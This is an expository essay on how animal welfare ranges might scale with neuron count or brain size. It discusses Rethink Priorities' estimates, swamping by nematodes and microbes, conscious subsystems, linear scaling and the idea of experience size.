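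Rethink Priorities estimated a similarly gentle slope using evidence about animals' abilities. It assumed hedonism, so an animal's welfare range depends only on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers asked what pleasure and pain might be for. Perhaps these feelings mark information as good or bad, let animals compare different options on a single scale, or help them learn. Each possibility suggests abilities that might accompany more intense feelings.

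The team then searched the literature for more than 100 such proxies in 11 farmed species. One proxy is reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another. Reviewers judged how likely each species was to have each trait. When the team found no relevant evidence, it treated the trait as absent, which lowers the estimates.

The team used several models to turn these judgements into welfare ranges. One weighted 37 proxies related to pleasure and pain equally, while another used only neuron counts. The team combined the models with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of results. It also adjusted for the chance that some animals have more moments of experience per second than people do, and for the probability that each species is sentient.

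The estimates published in January 2023 left out an equality model, partly because critics could accuse it of unfairly favouring animals. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the 2024 book, gives such a model 10% of the weight. The other weights are reportedly 60% for a simple additive model, which adds up proxies, and 30% for a neurophysiological model, which uses features of the nervous system.

The table compares the two sets of estimates, as fractions of the human welfare range. The last column shows each animal's welfare range under a power law with an exponent of 0.188, the slope Grilo fitted to the book's results.

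| Animal | Neurons | 2023 estimate (median) | Book estimate (mean) | Exponent of 0.188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 430 million | 0.515 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Chicken | 220 million | 0.332 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Octopus | 500 million | 0.213 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Carp | 13 million | 0.089 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Shrimp | 80,000 | 0.031 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Black soldier fly | 350,000 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.10 |

The estimates are very uncertain. In the 2023 results, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.005 to 1.03 for pigs and 0 to 1.15 for shrimps. Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders, and the book presents its results as a proof of concept. Fischer defends a looser claim, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours.

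The estimates for small and large minds are close partly because reviewers scored each trait as present or absent, so an animal with a basic form of reversal learning gets the same credit as one that is very good at it. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this limitation but says the literature offers no straightforward way to score most traits by degree. The team also declined to assume any difference between species that it couldn't support with evidence. In 2023, bees scored higher than salmon, which its researchers found implausible, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it.

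In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Nick Laing argued that choices like these tilted the results towards animals. Rethink Priorities generally answers that surprising results alone are not a good reason to reject the assumptions behind them. This answer seems fair for chickens, since we have no reliable intuitions about how intense their pain is, but it doesn't make the present-or-absent scoring a better measure of intensity.

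### Extending the slope to worms and thermostats

In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Grilo reports that an exponent of 0.188 on neuron count explains 78.6% of the variance in the book's welfare ranges. With that exponent, an animal needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the welfare range. Grilo fitted a straight line to the logarithms of neuron count and welfare range and made it pass through the human values.

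The fit describes the estimates, so it isn't separate evidence about how welfare scales. Neuron count also predicts some of the estimates poorly. In the table, shrimps have less than a hundredth as many neurons as carp but a slightly higher welfare range, which is nearly four times what the formula gives. The exact exponent also depends on the data chosen, since fitting the same kind of line to the six book means in the table gives about 0.16.

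With an exponent of 0.188 on neuron count, a nematode with 240 neurons has about a fortieth of a person's welfare range. Soil nematodes together would then have about 1.5 billion times humanity's weight, or about 1,500 times after a further discount of one in a million for doubts about sentience.

A thermostat has no neurons, but Chalmers treated it as a network with one unit. If we count that unit as a neuron, the thermostat gets just under 1% of the human welfare range, because going from 86 billion neurons to one reduces the range only about a hundredfold. If we also give it a 1% chance of being sentient, about 11,000 thermostats have the same expected weight as a person.

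### Does the method apply to such simple beings?

Fischer and Laura Duffy, who wrote the project's technical report, reject this kind of extrapolation. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* estimated the probability of sentience for eighteen organisms but welfare ranges for only eleven of them. Duffy told Grilo that the team did not consider the method appropriate for organisms without a complex brain or nervous system. Fischer had chosen adult insects as edge cases, and included silkworms, which are juveniles, only to see what the model would imply.

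Fischer compared the project to other models that researchers build for one purpose and hesitate to use for another. The team wanted to help people decide, for example, whether laying hens matter so much more than carp that they should take priority despite the difference in numbers. It did not try to build a general procedure for turning facts about any system into a moral weight. Fischer said that forming a view on nematodes or microbes would take a separate project, for which the team had no funding.

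Grilo asked what justified stopping where they did, since the project's estimates of the probability of sentience were close, at 8.2% for silkworms and 6.8% for nematodes. Fischer answered that the method shouldn't be used where sentience is extremely unlikely, though he had no precise cut-off. Grilo pointed out that "extremely unlikely" could mean 1% or one in ten billion.

Duffy replied that the 6.8% estimate deserved little trust. It came largely from Duffy's own reading of "probably not sentient" as a probability of 10–35%, while the other people whose views it drew on gave less than 1% or less than 2%. Grilo thought 6.8% was too low, citing Kristin Andrews's argument that the nematode *C. elegans* has several accepted markers of sentience, including pain receptors, associative learning and a response to painkillers.

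Grilo and Duffy also disagreed about how the models treat very simple organisms. Grilo calculated that, in the model with 37 proxies, an organism gets about 0.3% of the human welfare range for a single trait that reviewers think it probably lacks. "Probably lacks" still means a 12.5% chance of having the trait, and 0.125/37 is about 0.0034. Duffy answered that other models give much lower values, and offered 0.00027 as an example of how low a nematode's combined figure could be. Duffy added that this figure is high only for someone willing to multiply very small numbers by very big ones and act on the result. The expected-value sum multiplies numbers in this way, and at 0.00027 each, soil nematodes would together have 16 million times humanity's weight.

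Grilo also applied the calculation to bacteria, using scores from an early draft that Duffy said did not represent the team's position. Grilo gave bacteria a 0.5% chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a welfare range of about 0.8% of a human's. On these figures, the world's bacteria together have almost five million billion times humanity's weight. Grilo did not believe this figure either, and took it as a reason to distrust the method for simple organisms.

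Fischer and Duffy are right that we can learn little about worms from scores for pigs and shrimps. A model can be useful even if no one knows exactly where it stops applying. But someone comparing humanity with nematodes still has to use some welfare range for nematodes, and declining to estimate that range doesn't show that it is tiny.

Excluding animals simpler than those in the book would not prevent swamping. Soil ants and termites have more neurons than shrimps, so they fall within the book's range. With an exponent of 0.188, they together have about 1.5 million times humanity's weight, even if every smaller animal counts for nothing.

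Another of Duffy's reasons for denying that simple animals should dominate is a rejection of fanaticism. Duffy considers nematode sentience so unlikely that acting on it would amount to giving in to Pascal's mugging. This would avoid the conclusion consistently, but it relies on a rule about small probabilities, and welfare would still fall only gently as complexity falls.

As a compromise for animals with neurons, Grilo suggested taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of Rethink Priorities' welfare range and the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's. This lowers a shrimp's welfare range from 0.031 to 0.00017. Applied to the 0.188 slope, it gives an exponent of about 0.59. With that exponent, soil nematodes together still have about 500,000 times humanity's weight.

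### The branch predictor

The agent's-eye view has trouble with very simple systems, however few there are. Reducing Suffering reports a remark by Daniel Dewey, which Tomasik knew through Diego Caleiro. As a mind gets simpler, each state makes up a larger share of all its possible states. If that makes the state more intense, a system with only two states, pain and no pain, would "experience cosmic amounts of pain", while a person's pain would be a small part of a much larger whole. Taken literally, this implies that simpler minds feel more than complex ones, rather than the same amount.

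Tomasik's real-world example is the branch predictor, a circuit in a computer processor. Programs often reach a point where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The branch predictor guesses which way the program will go so that the processor can start work early. We can describe it as a very simple agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, so a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Tomasik considers a wrong guess morally trivial compared with a predator tearing a conscious zebra apart, but the two would be equally bad if every agent's worst outcome counted equally.

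A defender of equality can reply that a wrong guess seems trivial because branch predictors are almost certainly not sentient. We can't tell from our reaction to the example whether we are responding to a low credence that the circuit is sentient or to a small welfare range. But the defender must still say that if the circuit is sentient, its mistakes are as bad as the zebra's death, and many people will find that hard to accept too.

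In a footnote, Tomasik raises a further problem with the example. We could instead say that the circuit's goal is to minimise delay. The worst outcome is then an endless delay, perhaps because the computer breaks down, and an ordinary wrong guess is only slightly bad. The circuit does the same thing under both descriptions, but its mistakes move from the bottom of its scale to near the middle or top. We can at least look for evidence about what an animal would give up to avoid a shock, whereas the length and end points of a branch predictor's scale seem to be set by whoever describes it.

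One repair is to require a minimum level of complexity and weight all minds above it equally. This excludes the branch predictor but still weights snails and people equally. Tomasik finds it less attractive than a weight that changes gradually, because it gives absurd results at the boundary.

Black soldier flies show why it is absurd to give every animal with some minimum number of brain cells the same welfare range as a human. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* cites figures from Meghan Barrett that put their larvae at about 2,300 brain cells at the first stage of growth and 20,000 at the last. If the minimum were 10,000, a larva would start with no welfare range and acquire a full human one partway through its growth, when it gained a single cell. A different minimum would only move the same jump to a different animal.

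If we are unsure where the minimum lies, a larva's expected weight rises gradually instead of jumping, as our credence that it has passed the minimum grows. But as with any cut-off, a small chance that we have set the minimum too high is enough for swamping. If there is a 1% chance that nematodes are above it, their expected weight is 600 million times humanity's.

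## The view that welfare is proportional to neurons or parts

Linear scaling makes welfare range proportional to neuron count. This slope is much steeper than those Tomasik and Rethink Priorities suggest, and it allows quick comparisons between species. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed linear scaling as a rough rule in *What We Owe the Future*. He uses it to calculate that humanity outweighs all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one, according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*.

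### From neuron counts to weights

Adam Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, gives a worked example. A person has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so one unit of human welfare counts for as much as 390 units of chicken welfare. Suppose we can raise either ten people or 5,000 chickens from six to eight on a ten-point welfare scale. The people gain 20 units. The chickens gain 10,000 units of their own, which are worth 10,000/390 = 25.6 human units, so the chickens take priority. (Shriver prints 12.8 and gives the people priority, but that figure counts only one of the two points each chicken gains.)

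In 2015 Carl Shulman compared the linear rule with two others in which weight grows more slowly with brain size. MacAskill was then suggesting weighting animals by the logarithm of their neural mass, and others preferred the square root. Most of them were thinking about how much more weight to give cattle and pigs than chickens. Shulman added wild insects to the comparison, assuming 100,000 neurons for an insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow.

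| Rule | Insects with the weight of one chicken | Insects with the weight of one cow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Square root | 45 | 173 |
| Logarithm | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Shulman thought there were probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for each farmed land animal, and most farmed land animals are chickens. If there are 200,000 per chicken, the insects together have 100 times the chicken's weight under the linear rule, about 4,500 times under the square-root rule and 120,000 times under the logarithmic rule. Doubt about insect sentience does not reverse this. Seven of the 13 experts in a survey that Shulman cited put the chance that insects can suffer between 20% and 50%.

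Shulman concluded that people who favour the gentler rules should either revise them or give much more attention to how farming affects wild insects. The linear rule also favours the insects, but by a much smaller margin.

### More of the relevant neurons

The simplest argument for giving larger brains more weight is that they have more of whatever produces feelings. Reducing Suffering quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who argued in 2005 that people can presumably feel much more pleasure and pain than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. Tomasik adds that people have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. Their hedonic hotspots, the small brain regions that boost pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger, at a cubic centimetre compared with a cubic millimetre.

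For people and rodents, then, the total neuron count seems to track the amount of relevant tissue fairly well. But more tissue means proportionally more welfare only if each neuron contributes the same amount however many others there are. A hotspot a thousand times larger might produce a thousand times as much pleasure, but it might instead produce pleasure ten times as strong, or equally strong pleasure with finer gradations.

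Robert Wiblin's argument, which Tomasik also reports, avoids that assumption but proves less. It compares a Mouse with a Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the Mouse can and more, so it seems Mouse+ should count for at least as much, and for more if the extra abilities have any value. This shows only that adding machinery to a brain doesn't make it count for less, which is compatible with an exponent of 0.188 or of 2. Real species rarely fit the example, because a large brain isn't simply a small one with parts added.

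### Splitting a computer in two

A better test would change only a system's size. Nick Bostrom (2006) describes such a case in *Quantity of experience*, although he does not think it supports linear scaling.

Bostrom starts by supposing that someone makes an exact copy of a brain in severe pain. Duplication is his name for the thesis that there are now two painful experiences, while the rival thesis, Unification, is that there is still only one, produced by both brains.

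Bostrom defends Duplication partly by pointing out that if Unification were true, making the copy would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to avoid it. And if the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggest, every possible state of a human brain already occurs somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any new pain.

Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers get a reading of 3.1 kelvin for the cosmic background radiation, although its temperature is 2.7. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because far more observers get that one. But if identical experiences count only once, neither reading is more common than the other.

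If copying a brain adds experience, at what point does the new experience appear? Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and he turns one such computer into two in four steps:

1. The computer runs the program, with current flowing along its copper wires.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire and dividing it in half. No current happens to cross the plane.
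3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and do the same for the computer's other components.
4. We pull the halves apart. There are now two computers running the same program.

On one reading, this supports linear scaling. Inserting insulation where no current was flowing seems too trivial a change to create any experience. If the total amount of experience stays the same, each half must have half as much as the original computer, so experience is proportional to the amount of hardware.

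Bostrom rejects this reading and says that the amount of experience doubles at step 3. Before then, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this. Each half would now respond to its own inputs even if they differed from the other half's, so there are two independent computations. Wire thickness makes no difference, and each thin-wired computer has as much experience as the thick-wired original.

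The two readings correspond to different scaling exponents. If welfare scales with size as a power law with exponent *b*, dividing a fixed amount of material equally among *n* systems multiplies total welfare by n^(1−b). Splitting the computer in two leaves the total unchanged on the size-weighting reading, so *b* is 1, but doubles it on Bostrom's reading, so *b* is 0. The thought experiment therefore supports flat scaling if Bostrom is right about it. Tomasik leans towards Bostrom's view, while Paul Almond, whom Tomasik cites, argues that a mind running on more redundant hardware has more value.

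We can learn little about people and insects from either reading. The thick wires carry out exactly the same computation as the thin ones, whereas a human brain does many things that an insect brain doesn't. The case is relevant to neuron counts only to the extent that large brains contain redundant copies of the same circuits.

Some of the extra neurons in large brains seem to be copies of this kind, according to Chittka and Niven. Whether they would add experience depends on how they are connected. Bostrom considers a computer in which every component has a twin, but the outputs of each pair merge before reaching the next pair. This adds no second experience, because only the work of single logic gates is duplicated, and a single gate is "far too simple" to have an experience. As the stretches of separate computation between merges get longer, they eventually become complex enough to support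 a second stream of experience.

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' summary of Shriver's report imagined the opposite arrangement. One robot prefers the dark and runs on 1,000 redundant servers, which decide what it does by majority vote. Another prefers the light and runs on one server. The commenter thinks we should turn the light off when we leave, because the first robot's experience occurs a thousand times. Bostrom's test seems to support this if the servers work independently until they vote. Neurons in a brain exchange signals constantly, which looks more like the merging pairs than the separate servers, but counting neurons can't settle which they resemble.

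Tomasik also imagines a scientist moving half of someone's brain into a body that has died. Both halves rewire themselves until two people can live independently. The law would give them two votes, and Tomasik suspects that most people would care more about the two of them than about the original person, though perhaps not twice as much. Under linear scaling, their combined welfare range is no larger than the original person's. So this intuition, if we trust it, favours an exponent below 1.

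### Do neuron counts track pain?

Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments for why extra neurons should mean extra welfare. One possible argument is that extra neurons make animals more intelligent and that more intelligent animals can feel more. Shriver doubts both steps.

Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but a brain's processing power also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are and how fast they can fire. Small brains use more energy per gram, which lets them compute more densely. Insects can also do a great deal with few neurons. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, one tiny wasp has only 215 brain neurons with nuclei, yet such insects can fly, mate and search for hosts. Honeybees have a larger behavioural repertoire than moose, despite having far fewer neurons.

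Brain size can still be relevant. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* finds that bees with larger brains learn better. Size may be informative when comparing similar animals but much less so when comparing distantly related groups, as the swamping problem requires.

The step from intelligence to welfare is weaker still. We don't discount children's pain just because they would score lower on an intelligence test. Rethink Priorities suggests that intelligence may even reduce suffering, because a person in pain can take comfort in knowing that the pain will soon end.

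Perhaps neurons affect feelings more directly, and some brain studies support this. In one that Shriver cites, 20 minutes of painful stimulation over eight days increased the volume of grey matter in several regions. But people with chronic pain more often have less grey matter in regions associated with pain. Brain activity is just as hard to interpret. In 2013 Wager and colleagues trained a program to detect from a brain scan whether someone was in acute physical pain, and it was right more than 90% of the time. It relied on a pattern in which some areas became more active and others less. Researchers still can't tell which of two people is in more pain by comparing how many neurons are active in their brains.

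This evidence counts against a simple link between neurons and pain, but it comes only from humans. Shriver acknowledges that differences within a species are comparatively small. The neuron counts of a person and a nematode differ by more than eight orders of magnitude, so a relationship could be strong across species even if it is hard to detect among people.

Shriver also gives two theoretical arguments, the first of which is about single neurons. A neuron in a pain circuit receives signals and either fires or doesn't. If we moved it to a pleasure circuit, it could do exactly the same thing. Considered alone, the neuron is no more likely to contribute pain than pleasure, so adding one shouldn't change how much welfare we expect a brain to have.

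A supporter of neuron counts can reply that an extra neuron lets the whole brain feel both more pleasure and more pain. Shriver's second argument addresses that reply. In it, a chain of five neurons, each of which always triggers the next, replaces one direct connection in a small network. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input just as before. It seems implausible that its moral weight has increased by 62.5%, and no experiment could detect such an increase.

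The chain shows that neurons don't add welfare merely by being there. Neuron counts may still be a useful proxy, because brains tend to eliminate neurons that do nothing, so most of the extra neurons in a large brain presumably do something.

Neuron counts can mislead because many neurons do jobs that have little to do with welfare. Larger bodies need more neurons just to sense and move, and about 430,000 of a honeybee's 810,000 brain neurons are in the parts that process vision. But irrelevant neurons distort comparisons between species only if their share differs between species. If a tenth of the neurons in every brain produced feelings, counting only those neurons would give the same ratios between species as counting all of them.

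Another commenter on Rethink Priorities' summary used Wikipedia's figures to calculate what share of an animal's neurons might be relevant. For mammals and birds, the commenter counted neurons in the pallium, which includes the mammalian cortex, and for insects, those in the mushroom bodies, which handle learning and memory. The shares were 21.5% for people, 27.6% for red junglefowl (wild chickens), 20% for cockroaches, 17.7% for honeybees and only 2.5% for fruit flies, although some of the insect figures may be too low. Not everyone accepts that these are the relevant regions. If they are, counting only their neurons would hardly change how people compare with chickens or bees, but a fruit fly would lose almost nine-tenths of its weight relative to a person.

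Existing estimates of animals' moral value can't show which proxy is best either. A researcher replying on the same page reported that neuron counts correlate very strongly with how people value different animals, but that total brain size correlates about as strongly. It is hard to isolate one trait when there are so few species and so many traits rise together.

Shriver concludes that using neuron counts is better than ignoring animals altogether, and that they should be one component of a combined measure. Nothing in the report supports an exponent of exactly 1 rather than, say, 0.7 or 1.3.

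### Small circuits inside large brains

Another argument for linear scaling doesn't require a large brain's own pains to be any stronger than a small one's. If a simple loop of neurons can feel something by itself, then a large brain contains a great many loops that could do the same. Suppose the loop has *k* neurons and a welfare range of *w*, and the brain has *n* neurons. If every loop feels as much inside the brain as it would outside, the brain's total is at least

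(n / k) × w

On this view, a brain a million times the size of the loop would have at least a million times its welfare. The person whose brain it is may add more welfare, so the exponent relating welfare to size is at least 1.

This uses a premise of the swamping argument against it. Anyone who thinks a nematode might feel something because of its few hundred neurons should consider whether a similar circuit in a human brain might feel something too. In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) argues more generally that there is a real possibility that ordinary people contain other conscious subjects, whose experiences matter morally but who aren't responsible for what the person does.

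In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules give an argument with two premises. First, some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation. Second, a part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious inside a larger conscious system. Together, these premises imply that some parts of the brain are conscious subsystems, with experiences that the person can't report.

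Even low credences in these premises can have large effects. If each conscious subsystem needs as many neurons as a chicken's brain, a human brain has room for about 400. With a credence of 20% in each premise, and one conscious subject if the argument fails, the expected number in a human brain is

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

The expected number of subjects is larger if smaller subsystems can qualify. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain could contain 8.6 million circuits of that size. With a credence of 5% in each premise, and another 5% that circuits this small qualify as subjects, a human brain has about 1,076 expected subjects. If each of these credences is 20%, a human brain has 68,801 expected subjects and a chicken has 177. The human number is 389 times the chicken number, which is almost exactly the ratio of their neuron counts.

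These calculations assign each neuron to only one subsystem. Luke Roelofs, commenting on the report, called that assumption unmotivated. If subsystems could overlap, their number would grow faster than brain size.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from large parts of the brain. Roelofs points to the cerebral hemispheres, since people can live with one removed. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (Blackmon 2016) argues that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, then a typical human brain already hosts many minds. But two hemispheres would only double the count, which is trivial compared with the number of insects. Even for patients whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, a Rethink Priorities report on counting subjects gives at most a 10% chance that there is more than one subject.

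The case for small circuits relies on theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, says roughly that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many specialised systems. St. Jules argues that a smaller region could broadcast a state to its own parts. Unless reaching the whole brain is special, local broadcasting should also be enough for consciousness.

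Ned Block's 1978 "China brain" thought experiment supports the second premise. Block imagined a billion people with two-way radios, each doing the job of one component of a mind, together reproducing someone's mental organisation for an hour. He meant this as an objection to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system. If functionalism is true, the whole arrangement would have a mind. But the participants plainly wouldn't lose consciousness by joining in, so minds could contain other minds.

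Some theorists avoid this result with a rule against nested minds, and integrated information theory has one built in. *The Nesting Problem* (2020), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, asks what could justify such a rule. One example is the human gut, which is lined with a network of half a billion neurons, about as many as an octopus has. If an octopus is conscious, anyone who denies that the gut is conscious should be able to name a relevant difference.

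### Do the parts suffer when the whole does?

Tomasik takes seriously the idea that brains contain conscious subsystems, but he doubts that their feelings simply add up. Suppose a rat's brain contains the equivalent of 1,000 insect brains. When the rat injures itself, its high-level systems respond with suffering, but many of the smaller circuits keep passing along information as before. An insect with a brain the size of one of those circuits would respond to its own injury with its whole brain. The rat therefore probably suffers less than 1,000 times as much as the insect from a comparable injury.

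Tomasik illustrates this with a punch in the face. He imagines a human brain as a million "insects" with 100,000 neurons each. At any moment, 100,000 of these insects are suffering. A punch makes another 100,000 suffer, a tenth of the total. Since 100,000 is a million to the power 5/6, he suggests that the suffering from one injury scales with an exponent of 5/6.

Creating a person, unlike punching one, adds suffering in proportion to brain size, because it adds a lifetime of ordinary experience. If 100,000 of the brain's insects are suffering at any time, the brain accumulates a million insect-minutes of suffering in ten minutes of ordinary life, while a literal insect that suffers a tenth of the time accumulates one. The ratio is a million to one, the same as the ratio of their sizes, so the exponent is 1.

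The exponent of 5/6 depends on the brain size used in the example. If a brain had a billion insects and a punch again affected an extra tenth of them, or 100 million, the same method would give an exponent of 8/9. Because the affected share stays constant, the example describes linear scaling with a tenfold discount for injuries. An exponent below 1 would hold for brains of every size only if the share of circuits that respond to an injury shrank as brains grew. That may happen, since large brains are more specialised, but the example doesn't show it. Tomasik himself calls the numbers contrived.

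His general point still weakens the argument for an exponent of at least 1. The welfare range of a whole brain equals the sum of its circuits' ranges only if all the circuits can be at their best together and at their worst together. If some are content whenever others suffer, the brain never reaches either extreme.

Fischer and colleagues raise a similar problem. Even if subsystems are conscious, their experiences might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Or the subsystems might feel good or bad regardless of how the person feels, in which case we couldn't predict whether relieving someone's pain would help or harm their subsystems.

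They also give the first premise a low credence. Scientists who study consciousness often look for features of the brain that accompany people's reports of experience. If they find that signals loop back through people's brains whenever those people report seeing something, that doesn't show that anything containing a loop is conscious. Electrons influence other particles that influence them in return, but nobody has shown that this accompanies reports of experience. The claim that consciousness consists of loops is much more controversial than the claim that loops accompany people's reports.

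Functionalism also gives the first premise little support. A human brain has more than 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but functionalists care about what the neurons do. Evolution shaped a fly's brain to keep a fly alive and a piece of human cortex to contribute to a person's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect the piece to work like a fly's brain. Some functions that may matter for feeling, such as selective attention, also seem to require combining information from across the brain, which a brain is unlikely to do thousands of times at once.

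Shulman has suggested a version of this view that doesn't assume hidden subjects within a brain. On this version, experience may be made of small components, like pixels, and each colour or edge that the brain detects adds a little more experience. A larger brain would then have more experience within a single mind. Fischer and colleagues reply that on a hedonistic view only the pleasant and unpleasant components matter, and these are probably few.

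If the subsystems argument succeeded, humanity would outweigh insects mainly because human brains contain so many insect-like minds. If a brain has 8.6 million conscious subsystems, the person would have to feel 8.6 million times as intensely as each of them to account for half the brain's welfare, and Fischer and colleagues know of no theory that predicts such a gap. Almost all the welfare in a human brain would then belong to subjects of which the person is unaware.

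Weighting welfare by neuron count would not favour humans over animals in every practical choice. If a chicken and a person are given equal weight, campaigns for better conditions on chicken farms are estimated to do thousands of times more good per dollar than the best global health charities. Those campaigns would still be ahead after an adjustment of about 400 times in people's favour.

The argument also doesn't prevent the smallest animals from swamping human welfare, because if tiny circuits can be conscious, tiny animals are more likely to be conscious too. Fischer and colleagues note that an average person carries 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as the person's brain.

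A human brain could contain about 358 million nematode-sized circuits. If each circuit felt as much as a free-living nematode, soil nematodes would still have 169 times as much welfare as all of humanity's circuits, because they have 169 times as many neurons in total. The circuits' welfare also depends on the second premise, that being inside a larger mind doesn't prevent them from feeling anything, while the nematodes' welfare does not. At a credence of 20% in that premise, the nematodes' expected welfare is about 850 times the circuits'. If nematodes are certainly sentient, adding each person's own welfare would make the human total match the nematodes' only if that welfare were about 60 billion times a nematode's, and then the circuits would add almost nothing to the human total.

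### Counting cells instead of neurons

The same argument applies to bodies. Suppose that every living cell can feel a little, that all cells have the same welfare range, and that a body has at least as much welfare as its cells combined. A human body has about 3 × 10^13 cells, so eight billion people have about 2 × 10^23. Each person then counts for at least as much as 30 trillion bacteria, rather than the same as one bacterium, as when we count bodies.

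Counting the welfare of every human cell is still not enough for humanity to outweigh soil microbes. Soil contains about 3 × 10^29 bacteria and archaea, over a million times the number of human cells. Lowering the credence that cells can feel doesn't change the ratio of expected welfare, because the same credence applies to human cells and microbes. Humanity can have more total welfare only if people have welfare beyond that of their cells.

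We could object that a human cell is much larger than a bacterium. On the metabolic figures used earlier, an average human cell uses about 900 times as much energy as an average soil microbe. Weighting cells by energy use reduces the microbes' lead from a factor of more than a million to about 1,400. Counting smaller parts, such as chemical feedback loops within cells, doesn't obviously help, because bacteria contain them too.

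Linear scaling removes the advantage that populations get from being divided into many small individuals. Under flat scaling, a credence of one in 60 billion that nematodes have welfare is enough for their expected total welfare to equal humanity's. Linear scaling raises that threshold to about 0.6%.

Linear scaling gives a human neuron no more weight than a worm's, and humanity has less than half a percent of all the neurons in the populations that Grilo compared. Linear scaling therefore preserves human priority only if we substantially doubt that small animals are sentient. Someone who gives nematodes even a 1% chance of sentience can preserve that priority only if each neuron in a large brain contributes more to welfare than each neuron in a small one.

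## The view that welfare grows faster than size

If each neuron in a large brain adds more welfare than each neuron in a small one, the scaling exponent is above 1 and the scaling reply could succeed. If soil nematodes are certainly sentient, humanity's total welfare equals theirs when one human neuron counts for as much as 169 nematode neurons, which corresponds to the break-even exponent of 1.26. For someone who gives nematodes a 10% chance of sentience, a human neuron needs to count for only 17 of theirs, which requires an exponent of 1.14. These numbers are not extreme, but defenders of the reply need some reason to believe them.

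### Experience size

Philip Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that the welfare in an experience depends on its size as well as on how intense its pleasure or pain is. Many hedonists assume that only intensity matters. Trammell uses "experience" to mean everything that one subject feels at one moment, including a field of vision, pressure on parts of the body and perhaps an inner monologue. On this view, if two painful experiences are equally intense, the one that fills a larger field of feeling is worse.

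Vision is the clearest example. Closing one eye seems to shrink the visual field. The test is imperfect, because darkness partly replaces what was lost, but that darkness is hard to attend to while the other eye is open. Suppose a surgeon restores sight to a patient's blind eye. The patient's visual field grows, though it less than doubles, because the two eyes' views overlap. The patient still sees everything they saw before, and none of it looks smaller.

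Bodily feeling seems to work the same way. An ache in both arms is worse than an equally strong ache in one. Someone who has just lost an arm, and has no phantom sensations, presumably has a smaller field of bodily feeling, so an ice bath would be slightly less bad for them. Gaining weight doesn't enlarge this field, because it adds skin without adding sensory neurons.

In the simplest version of the view, an experience's welfare is the sum of the intensities in all the equally sized parts of the field. If the intensity is the same throughout, this comes to

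welfare = intensity × size

Trammell favours this version, but the general idea would still hold if two aching arms were only 1.5 times as bad as one. Size is also distinct from sharpness. Restoring sight to a blind eye widens the visual field, whereas correcting blurred vision adds detail to it.

Fischer's team left size out when it scored species for traits linked to intense feelings, and it found many of those traits in small animals. Fruit flies, for instance, show what look like symptoms of depression. On Trammell's view, a fly's depression could be as intense as a person's and fill the whole fly, but the fly has "just less room" for it. The same point answers the agent's-eye argument, because although an electric shock may be the most overwhelming event in a fly's life, the fly has less experience to overwhelm.

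### Does unpleasantness have a size?

Michael St. Jules, who worked on the conscious subsystems report, objected in the comments on Trammell's essay. Pain has a sensory part, an unpleasant part and a motivating part that draws our attention. The sensory part has a location, but St. Jules doubts that the unpleasantness does. The same brain structures seem to be involved in physical pain, in empathy with another's pain and in the pain of rejection, which may have no location. Attention can direct us to a burning hand even if the unpleasantness isn't located there. If that is right, a larger field adds places where pain can be felt without making the pain worse.

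Trammell replied that we clearly feel pain in one hand and not in the other, and that the view requires only some pains to have a location in this way. St. Jules agreed that the location of pain isn't an illusion. They still disagree about whether a pain's badness is also located where the pain is, and St. Jules believes researchers haven't settled this.

St. Jules is more sympathetic to the idea that welfare depends on how much attention a mind has, probably with diminishing returns to extra neurons. Trammell compares this to a spotlight on a wall. Adding red dots under the light makes the scene look redder, but once the lit area is full, more dots in the shadows make little difference. On this view, if the cold of an ice bath already fills our attention, putting the last dry arm in shouldn't matter. Trammell finds that hard to accept. Even if it is true, larger brains might have a greater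 capacity for attention.

Another commenter objected to the claim that deaf people have less capacity for welfare than hearing people. Trammell agreed that they may well not have less, because a brain that loses one sense often gives more of its resources to the others, which may make the remaining experience larger or more intense. This is why the amputation in the example has to be recent. His answer suggests that the size of the field depends on the brain rather than on the number of senses, which is consistent with a law based on neurons.

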